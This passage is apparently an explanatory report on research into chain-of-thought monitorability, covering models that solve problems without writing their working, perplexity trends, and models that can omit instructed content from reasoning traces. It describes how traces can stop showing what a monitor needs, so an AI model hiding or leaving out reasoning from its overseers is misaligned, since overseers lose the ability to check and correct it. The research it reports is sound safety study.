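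By December, the institute was more worried. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected.

One measure is how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out its working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The models the institute had tested earlier could only solve problems estimated to take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

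Reasoning steps that the model doesn't write down matter more for monitoring than any mixture of languages does. A model that can work out the remainder of 2^10 divided by 7 without writing anything might produce only "The remainder is 2." That trace earns the full language reward because it is entirely in English, even though it doesn't show how the model got the answer. This is harmless in arithmetic, but a monitor would need to see the steps if the model were deciding whether to delete a company's files.

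OpenAI's researchers looked for causes. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models reason without a trace, and how well they can control what a trace contains. Reasoning without a trace improved as the base model's perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

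A model has a perplexity of 4 if it gives every correct token a probability of 25%, and a perplexity of 2 if it gives every correct token 50%. Lowering perplexity is a central aim of pretraining, so this kind of reasoning is likely to keep improving unless developers change their approach. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) provides further evidence of the same relationship.

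Some changes in architecture had a similar effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its trace. Wang, Low and colleagues describe both measurements as imperfect substitutes for monitorability, since a model that can reason silently may still write its reasoning down. But they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

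The finding about control is a change from earlier in the year. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little ability to control their reasoning. But Cheng points out that at least one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had strong control, which nobody had noticed because the relevant test didn't exist when Google released it. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content they were told to omit from their reasoning, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

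A model with more control over its reasoning trace can presumably follow an instruction to reason in Korean more reliably, which would make a training reward for doing so less necessary. But that control also makes it less safe to assume that a clear Korean trace contains everything important.

The experts whom Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether future models will do most of their reasoning internally. If they do, monitors will have to rely more on actions and on measurements of the models' internal activity, and the language of the trace will matter less. For now, traces contain much that a monitor can use, even when they are written partly in Chinese.
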